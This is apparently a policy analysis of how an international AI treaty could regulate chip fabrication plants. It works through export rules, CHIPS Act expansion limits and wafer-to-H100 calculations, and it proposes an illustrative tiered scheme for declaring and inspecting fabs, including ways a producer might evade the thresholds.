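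A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer is approved or authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers from outside Taiwan and the partner countries cannot count as authorized, and the law firm expects immediate disruption for those not yet approved, notably Israeli ones. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had already said it would not enforce. The new rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

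It also contains the only true volume threshold in these export controls, measured in computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share workloads count together, so an operator cannot split a large cluster into several exempt ones.

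A threshold set in computing power treats 760 H100s the same as a smaller number of faster chips with equal total computing power, and it doesn't need to change when a new node arrives. A threshold set in wafers per month has neither advantage. But to apply a computing-power threshold, a foundry would have to know what happened to every wafer after it left, whereas a data-centre operator already knows which processors it has installed.

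### Subsidies that depend on node and capacity

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip plants in the United States. In return, recipients agree not to expand chip production substantially in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years, and the government can reclaim the whole award from a company that breaks the agreement. The Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023 defines a substantial expansion. Of the rules in force, it comes closest to regulating fabs by both technology and volume.

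The first test for a legacy plant is its technology. A plant qualifies if its logic chips are 28 nm or older, or if its memory is on the older side of the 2022 export limits (a DRAM half-pitch above 18 nm, or fewer than 128 layers of NAND). One draft AI treaty also uses the 28 nm line. Chips with non-planar transistors or three-dimensional packaging never count as legacy. The Department also excluded a list of chips critical to national security, such as radiation-hardened ones, even when their process is old enough to qualify.

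The rules also limit capacity, which for a fab means wafer starts. At an advanced plant, the recipient may not add cleanroom or other physical space that raises capacity by more than 5 per cent. For a legacy plant, the limit is 10 per cent. Beyond that, the company can still expand legacy production if at least 85 per cent of the output goes into products used in the host country, and it must notify the Department so that officials can check. The limit covers only growth from added space, so replacing an old machine with a faster one in the same room does not count. This makes the limit easy to verify, since new buildings are visible from the air, but it leaves out capacity gained through upgrades like this.

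A percentage limit on expansion does not spare small producers. An advanced fab starting 100,000 wafers per month may add 5,000, while one starting 4,000 may add only 200, so the larger fab may add more than the smaller one's entire output. The rule freezes the relative positions of existing companies. An absolute threshold, like the Convention's, is better for sparing small plants, though a percentage could still trigger notice. For example, an exempt fab that grew by a tenth in a year would have to report it.

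Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, had the most to lose because both run large fabs in China. In May 2023 South Korea's government asked the US government to reconsider the draft definition of a material expansion, but the final rule kept the 5 per cent threshold.

The CHIPS Act and the export controls also use different thresholds for "advanced" chips. A planar 22 nm fab is too new to count as legacy under the subsidy rule but does not count as advanced under the export rule. The same department wrote both rules for different purposes, and it based neither threshold on a calculation of how much AI computing a plant could supply.

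### When the government asked for production data

In September 2021, during the worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chip makers and chip users to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The department asked makers which nodes they ran, how much they could produce, what stock they held, how long customers had to wait and who the largest customers were for each product. Answering was voluntary, although Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had ways to compel companies to answer.

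More than 150 companies answered, including the largest foundries and memory makers, but they withheld customers' names. TSMC said it had not disclosed any customer's data, and the South Korean companies left out confidential customer information. A foundry's customers compete with one another, and they could learn about each other's next products from a list of who had ordered what at which node. Some in Taiwan and South Korea were also uneasy about giving such data to a foreign government, even a friendly one.

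The data on node, capacity and stock, combined across companies, were still enough for the Department to draw useful conclusions. In January 2022 it reported that the typical chip buyer's stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five, and that the worst shortages were in older chips, at nodes such as 40, 90 and 180 nm.

Chipmakers would probably accept a similar declaration that listed node and wafer starts but not customers. But without the customer's name, the declaration would not show whether a wafer held phone chips or AI processors. The 2025 foundry rule required foundries to report names and quantities four times a year, but as a condition of shipping without a licence, and for use by one government. An international body has no such leverage, so it would need either strict confidentiality or a question that leaves the customer out, such as how many wafers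 went into chips packaged with HBM.

In a later survey, begun in January 2024, the Department asked American companies where they got their legacy chips, out of concern about dependence on China. That December Raimondo said that two-thirds of American products containing chips had Chinese legacy chips in them, and that half of the companies, including some defence suppliers, did not know where their chips came from. A chip may pass through a designer, a packaging plant, a distributor and a circuit-board maker before it reaches the company whose name is on the product, so that company often cannot say which fab made it, while the fab's operator knows how many wafers it started last month.

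## Production data: how much AI computing a small plant could supply

American officials drew their lines between older and advanced chip plants without calculating how much AI computing an exempt plant could supply. Published figures allow a rough estimate based on the number of plants, how many processors fit on a wafer, and how much computing each processor can do.

### How many fabs there are

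Governments declare 4,617 OCPFs under the Convention, and the world has fewer than a third as many fabs. *The chip landscape*, from the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts 1,326 fabs in production and another 107 planned or under construction. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), from the chip equipment industry's trade association, lists 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 that may begin volume production in 2026 or later.

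The total depends on what counts as a fab. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) lists 424 fabs and lines that use 300 mm wafers, including research and pilot lines. The research firm Knometa, in a count SEMI published, found 167 fabs processing 300 mm wafers at the end of 2022. New construction explains only part of the difference. The number would be lower still if a treaty counted whole sites, as the Convention does. TSMC, for example, has eight production phases at one site in Tainan.

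Only a small minority of fabs make advanced logic. The table leaves out research and pilot lines and measures size in 300 mm wafers.

| Type of fab | Number in production | Average size, wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Logic at 7 nm or newer | About 30 (estimate) | 32,000 |
| Logic at 16/14 to 10 nm | About 20 (estimate) | 32,000 |
| Logic at 20 nm and older | 244 | 21,000 |
| DRAM and NAND memory | 79 | About 50,000 (estimate) |

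The OECD counts 48 fabs that can make logic below 20 nm but does not split them at 7 nm. Their average size implies a total capacity of about 1.5 million wafers per month. According to SemiMedia (2025), SEMI put capacity at 7 nm and newer at 850,000 wafers per month in 2024 and expected it to pass 1 million in 2026. That capacity is roughly three-fifths of the total, or about 30 fabs if all are the same size. The true number is probably lower because newer fabs tend to be larger. The memory estimate is the 4.1 million wafers per month that SEMI (2026) expects from 300 mm memory plants, divided by the OECD's 79 fabs.

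The 48 advanced logic fabs and 79 memory fabs total at most 127 plants. An inspectorate that made 200 visits a year, as the OPCW did in 2024, could visit each of them annually and still visit others. Most other fabs make older logic, power chips or analog chips, and many make more than one kind.

The OECD could not assign a chip type to 375 fabs, more than a quarter of those in production. It also warns that commercial data on process nodes are inconsistent and probably understate China's capacity. A declaration would fill some of these gaps, and for many plants it might reveal little that competitors cannot already buy. SEMI sells non-members a line-by-line spreadsheet of capacity, product type and node for $5,600, though many of its entries are estimates.

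### Who makes the parts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its *Methodology* that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's logic wafers at 5 nm and newer, with a range of 85 to 95 per cent. The *If Anyone Builds It* notes suggest that only two or three plants support the 5 nm process used to make most AI chips.

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung supplied HBM3, while Micron went straight from HBM2E to HBM3E. All three have developed HBM4. China's CXMT is trying to enter the market, reportedly with older generations. A threshold based on memory generation would therefore exempt almost none of today's HBM makers, because the companies with old products also have new ones. It could exempt a newcomer such as CXMT, the producer that rival governments would most want declared.

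Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the AI processors of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 10 per cent of advanced logic wafers, but about 90 per cent of HBM by value and 87 per cent of the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method. Nvidia alone accounted for 69 per cent of the HBM.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the logic share at about 12 per cent, using a smaller estimate of total supply. Both figures come to roughly 400,000 wafers a year, or 33,000 a month. One average advanced fab could therefore have made all the logic for these four companies' AI processors in 2025.

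In that year, an inspector choosing a leading-edge wafer at random would usually have found chips for phones or computers. AI's share is now rising quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, according to The Decoder, that AI-related wafers make up just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will reach 86 per cent in 2027. These figures cover a single node, and "AI-related" may include more than processors, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

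### Twenty-three wafers per month

An H100-equivalent is the computing throughput of one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose negotiators decide to worry about any plant that could supply 10,000 H100-equivalents a year.

A 300 mm wafer has enough area for 86 H100 dies, but only about 60 complete dies fit when a 3 mm rim at the edge is left unused. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* fits roughly 72 dies of 762 square millimetres on a wafer of the same size. Those dies have the same total area as about 67 H100 dies, so 60 is slightly cautious.

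The yield is the share of dies that work, and Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85 per cent for advanced nodes, with large dies doing worse. At 60 per cent, each wafer gives 36 working dies. The rest is short:

- A fab that starts one wafer per month makes 36 × 12 = 432 H100 dies a year.
- For 10,000 dies a year, it needs 10,000 ÷ 432, or about 23 wafers per month.

Packaging ruins a few more dies. If 97 per cent survive it, the fab needs 24 wafers per month instead of 23.

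Over the year this comes to 278 wafers, which an average advanced fab starts in about six hours. If the 400,000 wafers used for AI processors worldwide in 2025 had all carried H100 dies, they would have supplied about 14 million processors, so 10,000 processors is less than a thousandth of the total.

### The same sum at 12 nm and 28 nm

Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has a 12 nm die of 815 square millimetres, almost the same size as the H100's. Nvidia rates it at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's throughput. A fab making V100s would therefore need eight times as many wafers, about 185 per month, to supply the same computing power.

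That is still very little for a commercial plant. GlobalFoundries makes 12 and 14 nm chips at its Fab 8 in New York State. *List of Top Semiconductor Fabs In the United States (2026)*, from the market-research firm Blackridge Research, puts the plant's capacity at 30,000 wafers per month. The V100s would take up 0.6 per cent of that, or a little over two days' production each year. If the whole plant made V100s, it could in theory supply about 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year.

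Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which went into its data centres in 2015, was made on a 28 nm process. It performs 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, according to Google. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion in the same format, equal to about 21.5 of these TPUs. But the TPU's die is small, at most 331 square millimetres, so about 169 fit on a wafer. At 60 per cent yield, a plant processing one wafer per month would make about 1,220 TPUs a year. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 215,000 TPUs, which a plant could make in a year by processing about 177 wafers per month.

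The 28 nm chip's slight lead over the 12 nm one on this measure is misleading. The 28 nm chip, the first TPU, used circuits for 8-bit integers, which take up less silicon than circuits for the 16-bit floating-point numbers that developers have mostly used for training. It could only run models that other hardware had trained. It could handle 16-bit integers, but at a quarter of its 8-bit speed. The H100 slows by half in that format, so the requirement doubles to about 350 wafers per month.

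Counting operations also leaves out much of what makes a processor useful:

- Memory: The first TPU read its main memory at 34 gigabytes per second, about a hundredth of the H100's rate. For a large language model, its arithmetic circuits would spend most of their time waiting for data.
- Links: An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes per second and a V100 at 300. The first TPU had no direct links to other TPUs at all.
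- Power: 10,000 H100s draw up to 7 megawatts, and the V100s that replace them draw about 24.

These omissions all make the older plants look more capable than they are. A developer would struggle to train a model as fast on 80,000 V100s as on 10,000 H100s, because it would have to divide the work among eight times as many chips, with slower links between them.

Much older plants pose less risk. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) tracks more than 348 fabs and lines that use the smaller 200 mm wafers. Together they can process 7.9 million wafers per month, or about 23,000 per fab or line. Few of them run nodes newer than 90 nm. A 90 nm process fits roughly a tenth as many transistors into the same area as a 28 nm process, so the TPU calculation would give about 4,000 of these wafers per month, more than a sixth of an average plant's output. The chips would also be slower and use far more electricity.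 Nobody has a good reason to build AI processors this way, and it would be hard to hide.

### Memory needs more wafers than logic

TechPowerUp, citing an Nvidia whitepaper, reported that the H100 package has room for six HBM3 stacks, and the common 80-gigabyte version uses five. Each stack holds eight memory dies, so one processor needs 40 dies.

Epoch AI assumes that a memory stack measures 11 by 11 millimetres. About 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 60 per cent of them end up in a working stack, one memory wafer per month yields 3,600 dies a year, enough for 90 processors. Memory for 10,000 H100s a year therefore takes about 111 wafers per month, nearly five times as many as the logic chips need. The base dies at the bottom of the stacks take another 14 wafers per month.

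The ratio has held for newer products. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of 12 dies, or 96 dies in all. It does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so it uses about 40 dies per H100-equivalent.

Using older logic chips increases the demand for memory. The original V100 had 16 gigabytes in four stacks of four dies. The memory for 80,000 of them would take about 350 wafers per month, under the same assumptions about die size and yield. A government that tried to replace H100s with 12 nm processors would therefore need three times as much high-bandwidth memory, from an industry with only three established suppliers.

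### How the answer changes with yield and quantity

The first three columns of figures show the wafers per month needed to make 10,000 H100-equivalents a year. The last two keep the yield at 60 per cent and change the number of H100-equivalents.

| Product | 30% yield | 60% yield | 80% yield | 1,000 a year | 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 logic, 4 nm class | 46 | 23 | 17 | 2.3 | 231 |
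| V100 logic, 12 nm | 370 | 185 | 139 | 19 | 1,850 |
| First TPU, 28 nm, 8-bit | 354 | 177 | 133 | 18 | 1,770 |
| HBM3 for H100s | 222 | 111 | 83 | 11 | 1,110 |

Yield usually changes the estimate by a factor of two or three. A simple formula relates yield to die size: yield = e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A defect rate that gives the H100 a 60 per cent yield would give the smaller TPU about 81 per cent, so it is fairer to compare the H100 figure at 60 per cent with the TPU figure in the 80 per cent column.

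A fab with an immature process can have a far lower yield. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, describes anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre as usually good. At 0.5, the formula gives an H100-sized die a yield below 2 per cent, and the fab would need more than 800 wafers per month to produce 10,000 working dies. In practice, designers build in spare circuits so that many dies with a defect can still be sold. Nvidia, for example, sells H100s with 132 of their 144 processing blocks switched on.

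If a plant declared only its wafer starts, an inspectorate could not estimate how many processors it had made to within a factor of two. The inspectorate would also need the plant's actual yield, which is among chipmakers' most closely guarded trade secrets. Declaring the number of finished processors or memory stacks instead would avoid this problem.

The choice of quantity has a much larger effect. One draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-class chips, fewer than the working dies on a single wafer. The American rule on data centres has a threshold of about 760 H100s, which would take 21 wafers in total to make. The largest training runs need far more, but even making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would take less than 1 per cent of an average advanced fab's output, or about 6 per cent of Fab 8's at 12 nm.

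For this reason, a threshold in wafers per month works poorly as the only test. If negotiators set it at 185 wafers to keep any exempt 12 nm plant below 10,000 H100-equivalents a year, they would exempt university laboratories and some pilot lines but almost no commercial fabs. If they set it at 5,000 wafers to exempt real businesses, an exempt 12 nm plant could in theory supply 270,000 H100-equivalents a year.

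A wafer count would also not reveal a diversion of 177 wafers per month at a declared plant. An average older logic fab starts about 21,000 wafers per month, and machine repairs and changing orders ordinarily move that number by well over 177.

### What a trailing-edge fab would still need

An older fab needs more than spare capacity to make AI processors, and the other things it needs are easier to monitor than the wafers.

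The fab first needs a design made for its own process. A chip laid out for TSMC's 12 nm process can't be made at GlobalFoundries or at SMIC, China's largest foundry, without changes. Engineers have to redo the physical layout, test it and order a new set of masks, the plates whose patterns the lithography machines project onto the wafer. This typically takes a skilled team a year or more, which is an obstacle for a small company but less of one for a government that already has chip designers.

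The fab then needs memory. If it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would have to get it from one of the few makers, whose sales an inspectorate could track stack by stack, and it would also need advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists 11 TSMC facilities for this in Taiwan. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, up from at most 16,000 two years earlier, so packaging is becoming less scarce.

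A designer can avoid both requirements. The first TPU used ordinary memory and packaging. The American company Groq went further with its first chip, which GlobalFoundries made on a 14 nm process. It has no external memory and keeps all its data in 230 megabytes of memory on the die. Groq's figure for its 16-bit throughput is 188 trillion operations per second, so the calculation above gives about 105 wafers per month for 10,000 H100-equivalents. However, a single large language model has to be spread over hundreds of these chips, and they are designed for running models, not training them. A system that tracked only HBM would miss such chips. How much that matters depends on whether the agreement is meant to limit training or all use of AI.

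A plant can also change nodes or make chips at several. According to Tom's Hardware, the Taiwanese foundry UMC is moving from older nodes to 12 nm through a partnership with Intel. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm and can keep 85 to 90 per cent of the equipment. TSMC's Dresden plant, still under construction, is due to make both 28 and 22 nm chips with planar transistors and 16 and 12 nm chips with non-planar ones, so a single site would fall on both sides of the American line. The first phase of TSMC's site in Kumamoto, Japan, makes 28 and 22 nm chips. The company planned the second phase for 7 nm-class production but changed the plan to processes as new as 3 nm before the building was finished.

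## Treaty drafts and a worked set of tiers for chip plants

Advocates of an AI treaty have published detailed thresholds for data centres but left most of the rules for fabs to annexes not yet written. Their proposals still show which differences between fabs they think matter, and what they would have to add before a small or older fab could count on being left alone.

### What the proposals ask of fabs

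*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to make it safe. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. The authors chose 16 partly because that many H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

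Under Article VI of the draft, which covers production, inspectors would monitor every plant that makes or could make AI chips, including HBM plants and those that package, test and assemble processors. The article exempts no plant for low output, and it could be harsh on small producers. A plant must stop making AI chips for as long as the inspectorate cannot track its production. The article's only rule on volume lets the governing council cap the total number of AI chips made in a year, so that no country builds up enough spare capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead.

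The draft defines an "advanced" chip as one made at 28 nm or newer, and members would need permission to sell such chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members. This threshold governs trade, but it may also exempt older plants indirectly. The draft defines AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, so a plant whose newest process is 40 nm could not make an AI chip under the treaty, and there would be little reason for Article VI to cover it. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip plant to an annex.

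The authors acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so their cluster rule for data centres adds up computing power whatever the chips are. Whoever writes that annex will find this harder to do for a fab, because its computing power depends on which chips it makes.

The related treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* has the same two lines. A footnote to the treaty's Article II describes the 16-processor limit as twice what the book called clearly safe, and the website's notes say the limit may have to fall to 8.

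*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one government could check another's fabs. A registry would list the main plants in the supply chain, companies would document each transfer of components, and inspectors or cameras would confirm each fab's declared capacity. Scher and Thiergart think fab inspections could be ready in less than a year. They set no threshold by node or output in their entries on registration and inspection. For data centres, they mention 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents as possible thresholds but do not choose one.

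Inspectors could also estimate a fab's output without relying on its records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. They cite the OPCW's three schedules as a precedent for matching inspections to risk, but do not sort fabs into tiers or exempt any.

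*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers, but they sort equipment and materials, not plants. The first includes the most advanced lithography machines and chip-design software, the second includes masks and pure gases, and the third covers tools for advanced packaging and HBM. The paper also proposes an oversight body that could follow the model of the IAEA or the OPCW. Every maker of a qualifying chip would register its plants and report its production volumes, and performance tests would determine which chips qualify. A company would also need a licence to produce above a set amount. That amount resembles an inspection threshold, but the paper gives no figure for it, and a company below it would still have to register.

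In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus on how states could check what other states do with their computers. They assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so rules must apply to small data centres too. If they are right, exempting low-volume fabs is harder to defend, because a country could combine the output of several small plants without gathering the chips in one place.

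### An illustrative scheme

The illustrative scheme below applies the Convention's method to fabs to show which ones it would exempt. None of these authors has proposed it.

A government must declare a plant whose potential output exceeds 1,000 H100-equivalents a year, and the plant becomes open to inspection above 10,000. The Convention uses the same one-to-ten ratio for Schedule 2. Potential output is what the plant could supply if it used all its wafer starts for a capable AI chip suited to its process. Actual output would be a poor test, because a fab that makes only phone processors today could switch to AI chips within months.

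The figure of 10,000 has some basis. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of about that size but might not find one of 1,000. Other governments would therefore have a fair chance of noticing if an owner gathered several years of output from an exempt plant in one place, but much less chance if the owner spread the chips over many sites.

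A threshold of 10,000 H100s is far too high for the strictest agreements. Using the same calculation as for the 16-processor limit, 10,000 H100s would exceed the compute threshold in the draft's ban on large training runs in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would exceed it in 12 days. The scheme suits a looser agreement, such as one that caps the size of data centres.

The table converts both thresholds to wafers per month, using the earlier calculation with a 60 per cent yield. The last column gives the number of H100-equivalents that one wafer per month could supply in a year or, for memory, the number of H100s it could equip.

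| Tier | Plants | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | H100-equivalents a year per wafer per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logic at 7 nm or newer | 2.3 | 23 | 432 |
| 1 | HBM of any generation | 11 | 111 | 90 |
| 2 | Logic at 16/14 to 10 nm, or older logic with non-planar transistors | 19 | 185 | 54 |
| 2 | Other DRAM that counts as advanced under the American export rules | 11 | 111 | 90 |
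| 3 | Planar logic at 28 to 20 nm | 18 | 177 | 57 |
| 4 | Older logic, older DRAM, flash memory, and analog, power and sensor chips | None | None | Not counted |

The tier 3 figures use the 8-bit speed of Google's first TPU. The draft agreement supports this choice because it measures computing power in the same units as the American rule on data centres. In these units, the TPU scores 736 and the H100 scores 15,840.

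A site's potential output is the total across all its processes. At TSMC's Dresden plant, for example, the total would include both the 28 and 22 nm lines and the 16 and 12 nm lines. The Convention, by contrast, does not add phosgene to unlisted chemicals. Logic and memory stay separate, because a processor needs both and adding them would count the processor twice.

Inspectors would visit each tier 1 plant above the inspection threshold at least once a year. These plants would declare exact wafer starts and the number of AI or HBM dies they finished. In tiers 2 and 3, the inspectorate would choose plants to visit at random, giving more weight to those with relevant equipment. Plants in these two tiers would declare only a range. As in the Convention, the lowest range would end at the inspection threshold. The others would run from there to 1,000 wafers per month, from 1,000 to 10,000, and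 above 10,000.

Five further rules adapt the scheme to the way fabs work:

- **Laboratory allowance.** A research laboratory that sells no chips may count the wafers it finishes as working chips instead of its capacity. If it finishes 25 or fewer a year, its government does not declare it. Even at the leading edge, 25 wafers would yield only about 900 H100 dies.
- **Logic exclusion.** A tier 3 plant avoids routine inspection if every chip it makes scores below 150 on the draft's measure, about a hundredth of an H100.
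- **Memory exclusion.** A DRAM plant in tier 2 avoids routine inspection if it has no tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in a memory stack.
- **Notice of new tools.** Any plant that orders equipment for a higher tier, or for through-silicon vias, tells its government when it places the order. The government then has 30 days to tell the inspectorate.
- **National totals.** Each government reports its country's total wafer starts in each tier, including those at exempt plants, and its imports and exports of HBM stacks.

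Inspectors need a way to apply the logic exclusion without seeing every customer's design. At the first TPU's performance density, a 28 nm die would have to be about 68 square millimetres to score 150, so inspectors could pass any die smaller than about 65 square millimetres on size alone and ask about larger ones. A driver-assistance chip that performs 2.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second would score 20, which would put its maker well inside the exclusion.

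Packaging plants would need a similar rule. Each H100 has five HBM stacks, so 10,000 H100s a year correspond to 50,000 stacks. A packaging plant could declare once it mounted 5,000 stacks a year and be open to inspection at 50,000.

### Sorting six plants

The 12 nm foundry in the next table is GlobalFoundries' Fab 8, and the other five plants are typical cases. The foundry, car-chip and DRAM fabs have the average sizes given earlier for their types. The sizes of the pilot and research lines are assumptions.

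| Plant | Wafers per month | Potential H100-equivalents a year | Treatment | What spares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge foundry fab | 32,000 | 13.8 million | Tier 1, visited every year | Nothing |
| 2 nm pilot line | 500 | At least 216,000 | Tier 1, visited every year | Nothing |
| Research line with 7 nm tools | 200 | 86,400 by capacity, 720 by finished wafers | No declaration | Laboratory allowance |
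| 12 nm foundry | 30,000 | 1.6 million | Tier 2, open to inspection | Nothing |
| 28 nm car-chip fab | 21,000 | 1.2 million | Tier 3, declared but not routinely inspected | Logic exclusion |
| Commodity DRAM fab | 50,000 | Memory for 4.5 million | Tier 2, declared but not routinely inspected | Memory exclusion, until it orders tools for vias |

Only the research line qualifies for the volume allowance, and only because the allowance counts finished wafers. The line finishes 20 a year, since most of its wafers go through a few experimental steps and never become chips. The pilot line doesn't qualify because its owner is preparing to sell what it makes. Its 2 nm process could fit more computing power on a wafer than the H100's 4 nm-class process, so the figure for its potential output is a minimum.

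The commercial plants are so far above the thresholds that the exact numbers hardly matter. Setting the inspection threshold at 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,000 would not change how any of the six plants is treated. Even a threshold of a million would exempt only the pilot line from inspection. To exempt Fab 8 by volume, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 1.6 million a year, more than a tenth of what the wafers used for AI processors worldwide in 2025 could have supplied.

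The table does not include a 90 nm fab making car or power chips, which would fall in tier 4 whatever its size because of its node. There are many such fabs. The OECD classified 951 of the world's fabs by chip type, and at most 371 of them make logic or memory and could fall in the first three tiers. The real number is probably much lower, because many of those logic fabs run nodes older than 28 nm and some of the memory fabs make flash.

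The thresholds will also become outdated. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI to about a third each year, so a model that needs 10,000 H100s to train would need only about 1,000 two years later. On that trend, the inspection threshold would have to fall to the declaration threshold within two years to offer the same protection. Lower thresholds would not affect commercial fabs, but more laboratories and pilot lines would need to report. The draft agreement has a procedure that could handle such changes. In an emergency, its technical body can change the limit on clusters immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

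### Splitting production and renaming nodes

A company could try to stay below the thresholds by splitting production among sites. To supply 100,000 H100-equivalents a year at 12 nm, it needs about 1,850 wafers per month. It could avoid inspection with ten plants making 185 wafers a month each, or avoid declaration with about 100 plants making no more than 19 each.

This would make little commercial sense. Each plant needs its own cleanroom and a full set of tools, and an expensive lithography machine that handles 19 wafers a month would sit idle almost all the time. A government might accept the cost, but it would have to buy many times more equipment than the same output would otherwise require, and equipment sales are among the easiest things to track. The scheme could also count plants with the same ultimate owner together, which the Convention does not do for chemical sites.

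Splitting the process itself is more plausible. One plant could make the transistors and send the wafers to another for the wiring, or a memory fab could send finished DRAM wafers elsewhere for the vias. Each company might then claim that the other makes the chip. The treaty could assign a wafer to the plant that patterns its transistors and require both plants to record the transfer. For memory, any plant that adds vias would count as an HBM plant, even if it makes no memory cells.

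Renaming a process would be easier than either kind of splitting. Node names are loosely defined, so a company could sell its 7 nm process as an improved 14 nm one. In this scheme, the new name would reduce the detail the company had to declare and make an annual visit less certain, but a commercial fab would be open to inspection in either tier. A company would gain more by passing off a 28 nm process as 32 nm, because it would then leave the system altogether.

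The remedy is to define the tiers by physical measurements that an analyst can take from a chip bought on the open market, without entering the plant. Given the trouble the United States had with DRAM, negotiators would do well to test their measurements on chips from each major producer first.

Inspectors can also check a plant's equipment. Wasil and colleagues point out that an inspector who finds an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine can tell fairly easily what chips the plant could make. The absence of an EUV machine is weaker evidence, because fabs can make 7 nm-class chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, as China's SMIC has done.

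### Converting an exempt fab

An exempt plant could also change what it makes. The times below are rough estimates for an owner who already has a finished chip design. A new design would typically add a year or more.

| Change | What the plant needs | Rough time | What could give warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chips to AI processors on the same advanced line | New masks | 3 to 6 months | Routine inspection |
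| 28 nm car chips to 28 nm AI chips | New masks | 3 to 6 months | A visit, or a chip found on the market |
| Ordinary DRAM to HBM | Tools for vias, thinner wafers, and customers' tests | 1 to 2 years | Notice of new tools |
| 28 nm planar to 16 or 12 nm non-planar | A new process and many new tools | 2 to 3 years | Notice of new tools |

Notice of new tools works well for the two slow conversions, because it gives governments a year or more to ask questions and equipment makers can confirm the orders. It does not help with the car-chip fab, which needs no new equipment and could reach the inspection threshold with less than 1 per cent of its wafers.

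Excluded plants therefore need to face some chance of a visit. Suppose inspectors picked one in 20 of them at random each year and arrived at short notice. A fab that cheated for five years would have about a 23 per cent chance of being visited in that time. This might deter a company, which could lose its customers and licence, more than a government that had ordered the cheating.

A better defence of the exclusion is that 28 nm processors are of little use for training a large model without HBM, and the plant would have to buy HBM from a supplier that the scheme already tracks. An agreement that limited only training could accept this risk more easily than one that restricted every use of AI.

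Under the draft agreement, inspectors would oversee a plant's conversion from AI chips to other work, and monitoring would then end. But the owner might keep the masks and trained staff and convert the plant back. The illustrative scheme counts potential output, so the plant stays in its tier for as long as it has the equipment, even if the owner promises to make something else. A longer look-back period, like the Convention's three years for Schedule 2 chemicals, would add little here.

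### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers would object that competitors could learn a great deal from declarations. For example, a foundry's wafer starts at each node reveal how well its newest process is selling. The registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would go further, requiring chipmakers to report technical specifications and sales records as well as volumes.

The illustrative scheme requires less disclosure. It converts wafers into potential output using a standard yield of 60 per cent, so a plant never has to disclose its own yield. Plants in tiers 2 and 3 report only ranges, and no plant has to name its customers. Most declarations would be less precise than the estimates competitors can already buy.

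Tier 1 plants would risk exposing more confidential information, because they report exact numbers. If a foundry had only one large buyer of AI processors, its count of finished AI dies would nearly disclose the size of that buyer's order. The inspectorate could keep each plant's figures confidential and publish only national totals, but in a country with a single plant, the total would be that plant's figure. Inspectors from a rival state would also see the production line, even if the host covered the most sensitive machines.

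According to Scher and colleagues, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles kept inspectors out of former missile plants but let them watch the gates. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray them. This would work less well for fabs, because the wafers for 10,000 H100s fit in 12 standard carriers of 25 wafers each, which would fit in the back of a van. Inspectors would also need a count of blank wafers coming in and finished ones going out, and the fab would have to let them check the count at random.

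Notice of new tools may be the most sensitive item, because an equipment order reveals a company's plans a year or two ahead. The inspectorate needs this notice early, but other governments do not need the details unless the company fails to explain the order. The treaty could let the inspectorate keep those details confidential until the tools are running.

### The case for a simpler rule

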